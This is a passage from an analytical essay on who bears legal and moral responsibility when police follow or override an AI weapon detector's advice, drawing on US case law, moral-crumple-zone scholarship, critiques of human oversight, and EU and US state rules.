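The department knew that the license plate reader made errors. It trained officers to read the plate themselves and to confirm that the number was wanted before they stopped anyone. Esparza had the number confirmed, but nobody read the plate, and the department had no policy on whose job that was.

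The trial court ruled for the city and Kim, calling his assumption that Esparza had checked the plate a reasonable mistake. The Ninth Circuit reversed in May 2014. It held that a jury could find that Kim had no grounds for the stop, that the stop amounted to an unlawful arrest, and that the force was excessive. It refused at that stage to give Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violate a clearly established right. The court also revived the claim against the city but left the question of liability to a jury.

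The opinion states that police can't stop a driver on an unverified alert alone, and the EFF, a digital rights group, says the decision put police on notice of this. But the city had not disputed the point, so the judges didn't have to settle it. Their reasoning about when an officer can rely on a colleague is more informative. If Esparza had said he had checked the plate, Kim could reasonably have relied on him, even if Esparza was wrong. But Esparza had said nothing about checking it, and Kim knew that the wanted plate belonged to a truck.

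### What the case implies for advice on force

Applying this ruling to a machine that advises on force is an inference. The ruling suggests that a machine's warning of a gun wouldn't excuse an officer who had time to look at the suspect's hands and didn't, especially if the department had taught officers that the detector makes mistakes. Kim had the length of a red light to read a plate, and courts would probably expect much less checking from an officer who had one second.

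Passing on an alert doesn't count as verifying it unless the person says they checked it. A department should therefore decide who checks alerts and have that person state the result.

A correct warning wouldn't justify force by itself either. The Ninth Circuit said that even if Kim had good grounds for the stop, those grounds alone would not justify pointing guns at a woman who was cooperating. The officers could have kept their weapons pointed at the ground. By the same reasoning, an accurate report that a man has a gun doesn't by itself make it lawful to shoot him.

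The case is less useful on advice to hold fire, because nobody in it received such advice. It also binds only courts in the western states.

### The four outcomes

The table applies general American legal principles to a machine that tells an officer what a suspect is holding. Its entries are predictions, not summaries of decided cases. Advice counts as right if it identifies the object correctly.

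| What the officer does | Officer | Agency | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | Usually safe, unless the force was unjustified anyway | Usually safe | Usually safe |
| Follows wrong advice | Depends on whether relying on it was reasonable | At risk if it knew of the errors or neglected checks | May face a claim, but has several defences |
| Overrides right advice | At greatest risk after shooting someone | At risk if it tolerated careless overrides | Can point to the correct warning |
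| Overrides wrong advice | Usually safe, but may have to explain | Learns of a fault it should act on | Learns of a fault it should fix |

**Following correct advice.** If the machine correctly reports a phone and the officer holds fire, nobody has reason to sue. If it correctly reports a gun and the officer shoots, the officer must still show that the person posed a threat.

If the machine wrongly reports a gun and the officer shoots a man holding a phone, a court may excuse the mistake, because courts judge officers on what they could reasonably have known. A city isn't liable under federal civil rights law just because it employs the officer. The man's family would have to show that a city policy or custom caused a constitutional violation, such as an instruction to act on warnings that the department knew were unreliable. But if the officer's reliance on the machine was reasonable, there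 may be no violation, and the claims against both the officer and the city could fail.

The family might then sue the vendor. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, argues that contracts limiting liability and problems in negligence and product liability law distance AI companies from the harm and make it harder for victims to recover money. A vendor could also argue that the officer's decision caused the death. Sinclair's strict-liability rule would help the family, but he proposed it for robots that use force themselves.

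Officers who follow wrong advice can still face discipline. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

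**Overriding correct advice.** If the machine correctly identifies a phone and the officer shoots anyway, the warning is evidence that the officer had reason to doubt there was a gun. If it correctly identifies a gun, but the officer holds fire and the suspect kills a bystander, a federal claim would usually be weak because the US Constitution generally doesn't require police to protect people from private violence. The legal risk therefore falls mainly on officers who shoot, though the department could still discipline an officer for failing to act.

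**Overriding wrong advice.** An officer who sees a pistol and fires in self-defence, despite the machine reporting "phone in hand", should have a good legal defence. But the machine's record will contradict the officer's account until someone finds the pistol. If the machine reports a gun and the officer recognises a phone and holds fire, there may be no complaint or record. The department should still record these cases because they show how often the detector is wrong. Lawyers could later use those records to prove that the department knew about the errors.

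### When a logged warning becomes evidence

Suppose a log shows that the machine sent "phone in hand" four seconds before an officer fired. In a lawsuit, lawyers for the family of the person shot could demand the log and argue that a reasonable officer would have looked again. Since Barnes v. Felix, they could also cite warnings from earlier in the encounter.

The log could also matter if the man survives and prosecutors charge him with threatening the officer. *Police AI Policies*, a model policy for police departments, requires officers to disclose in the case file which AI systems they used in the investigation and for what purpose. This disclosure helps prosecutors meet their duty to give the defence favourable evidence, which could include a record that the machine detected only a phone.

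A log showing that the machine sent a message doesn't prove that the officer heard it over shouting or traffic, and a message sent half a second before the shot came too late to help. The log should also include the machine's error rate. If two in five objects that the machine labels as phones at night turn out to be weapons, the label is weak evidence that the officer should have held fire.

Knowing that the log exists may affect what officers do. Consider only the discipline an officer expects, weighed in the same way as the costs of false alarms and misses. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *A* the penalty for overriding right advice, and *B* the penalty for following wrong advice. Overriding has the lower expected penalty when:

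*q > A / (A + B)*

If a department punishes a mistaken override nine times as severely as mistaken obedience, an officer can expect less punishment for overriding the machine only when more than 90 percent sure that it is wrong. An officer who is 80 percent sure would risk less punishment by following it. The machine would still be an adviser under the rules, but it would have much of the practical authority.

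Officers don't weigh the risk of discipline while facing a gunman, and fear of dying may influence them more. But they notice which colleagues get into trouble, and may learn from that before an encounter begins.

Giving an officer less freedom to act may not shift blame to the vendor. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people oversaw an AI system with six, four, two or one possible interventions. The number of options made little difference to how responsible participants held the AI and its developer.

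*Police AI Policies* calls for yearly audits of system logs and for training officers to verify AI output where applicable. Officers who break the policy can face suspension or dismissal, but the policy doesn't require them to oby a machine. A department could add that rejecting the machine's advice is not in itself misconduct, and its audits could give equal scrutiny to cases in which officers followed wrong advice and cases in which they rejected correct advice.

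### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and so protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off, but attention soon turned to the safety driver.

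Suppose a vendor sets a weapon detector's threshold too low, a department deploys it without testing it in the dark, and an officer with one second to decide shoots a man holding a phone. If the chief then says the officer should have verified the warning, the officer takes the blame for decisions other people made months earlier.

However, officers often have more control than Elish's operators did. An officer behind cover can wait, look again or ignore the advice, and the state gives officers unusual powers partly because it expects them to use judgement. American officers also often avoid punishment, as in Aurora, where prosecutors declined to bring charges. People whom police hold at gunpoint may then be harmed without anyone being held responsible.

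Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry.

Experiments on blame have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. The person blamed is also not always the one who pays. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, but American cities usually pay damages for their officers. An officer's career and conscience may be at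 greater risk than their savings. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams that use AI, warns that operators who take unfair blame can suffer moral injury.

A fair inquiry would examine whether the officer could see the suspect's hands, had time to check the system's advice and was free to disagree with it. If the officer lacked any of these, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed and approved the system.

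### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people usually can't provide the protection these policies promise. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

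Ben Green's second argument is that a human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics pointed to its limitations, the agency defended it as only a "second opinion". Green thinks this lets an agency take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures. A police department could likewise defend a poor weapon detector by saying that the officer always decides.

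He finds a similar problem in State v. Loomis, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score. The court was reassured that the score had not changed the sentence. But advice is useful only if it sometimes changes decisions, and then its quality matters even when a person makes the final decision.

One reply is that a poor check may still be better than none. Ben Green agrees that governments shouldn't just leave decisions to algorithms, and he cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for instance by asking people for their own judgement first, but he doubts that this would fully solve the problem.

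In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine as one system instead of carelessly adding a person to the machine. For police, that would mean setting standards for what the officer can see, the time they have and their training, as well as for the detector's accuracy. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that British and EU law should recognise that some arrangements fail for reasons the human can't control, and should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

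Ben Green proposes moving the main check to before deployment. An agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works, then win public approval. Its leaders would have to justify the system before an officer had to rely on it, though this would not prevent every mistake.

### European law

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive restricts police decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law may authorise such decisions with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention, but that right would be of little use after a machine had shot someone.

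Article 11 seems not to cover an AI adviser, because the officer decides, but advice that officers almost always follow might itself count as an automated decision. Britain's data protection regulator has said of a similar rule in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, that the rule still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps a decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The court was not considering police, so its ruling supports this reading of Article 11 only by analogy.

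Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems, and identifies challenges in enforcing the awareness requirement. It proposes that technical standards refer to current research on the bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since Holbrook's participants often deferred to a robot even after it told them it was fallible.

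The Act's list of high-risk uses does not explicitly mention advice on force. The police entries include tools that assess a person's risk of offending, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during investigations. Another entry covers systems that set priorities for emergency calls and dispatch. A system that predicts whether a man is about to attack could arguably count as assessing his risk of offending. A detector that only distinguishes phones from guns probably wouldn't, even though its output could lead directly to a shooting. Whether either system is high-risk would depend on its intended purpose and on how regulators and courts interpret the list.

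Even a system on the list would not have to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### American state laws and police policies

State laws on how police may rely on AI mostly cover tools other than use-of-force advice. Washington requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. Maryland's 2024 facial recognition law bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires officers to disclose when AI helped write a report, sign to confirm they reviewed it, and keep the first draft.

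None of these laws sets a rule for advice on force, but each could suggest one. A state could prohibit officers from shooting based only on a machine's warning, and require departments to keep the original warning with the officer's report. The state would have to word the first rule carefully, because an officer may have no time to gather more evidence before an attack.

Police model policies offer similar guidance. In 2010 the International Association of Chiefs of Police advised officers to compare the plate with the alert before a stop, and to confirm its status with a dispatcher or computer when circumstances allowed. *Police AI Policies* lists threat detection systems among the tools it covers. It makes a "Chief AI Officer" responsible for ensuring that the department evaluates each system before deploying it, including evidence of whether it works and how it might affect civil rights.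 This resembles the first stage of Ben Green's proposal, but the policy doesn't require public approval of the system.
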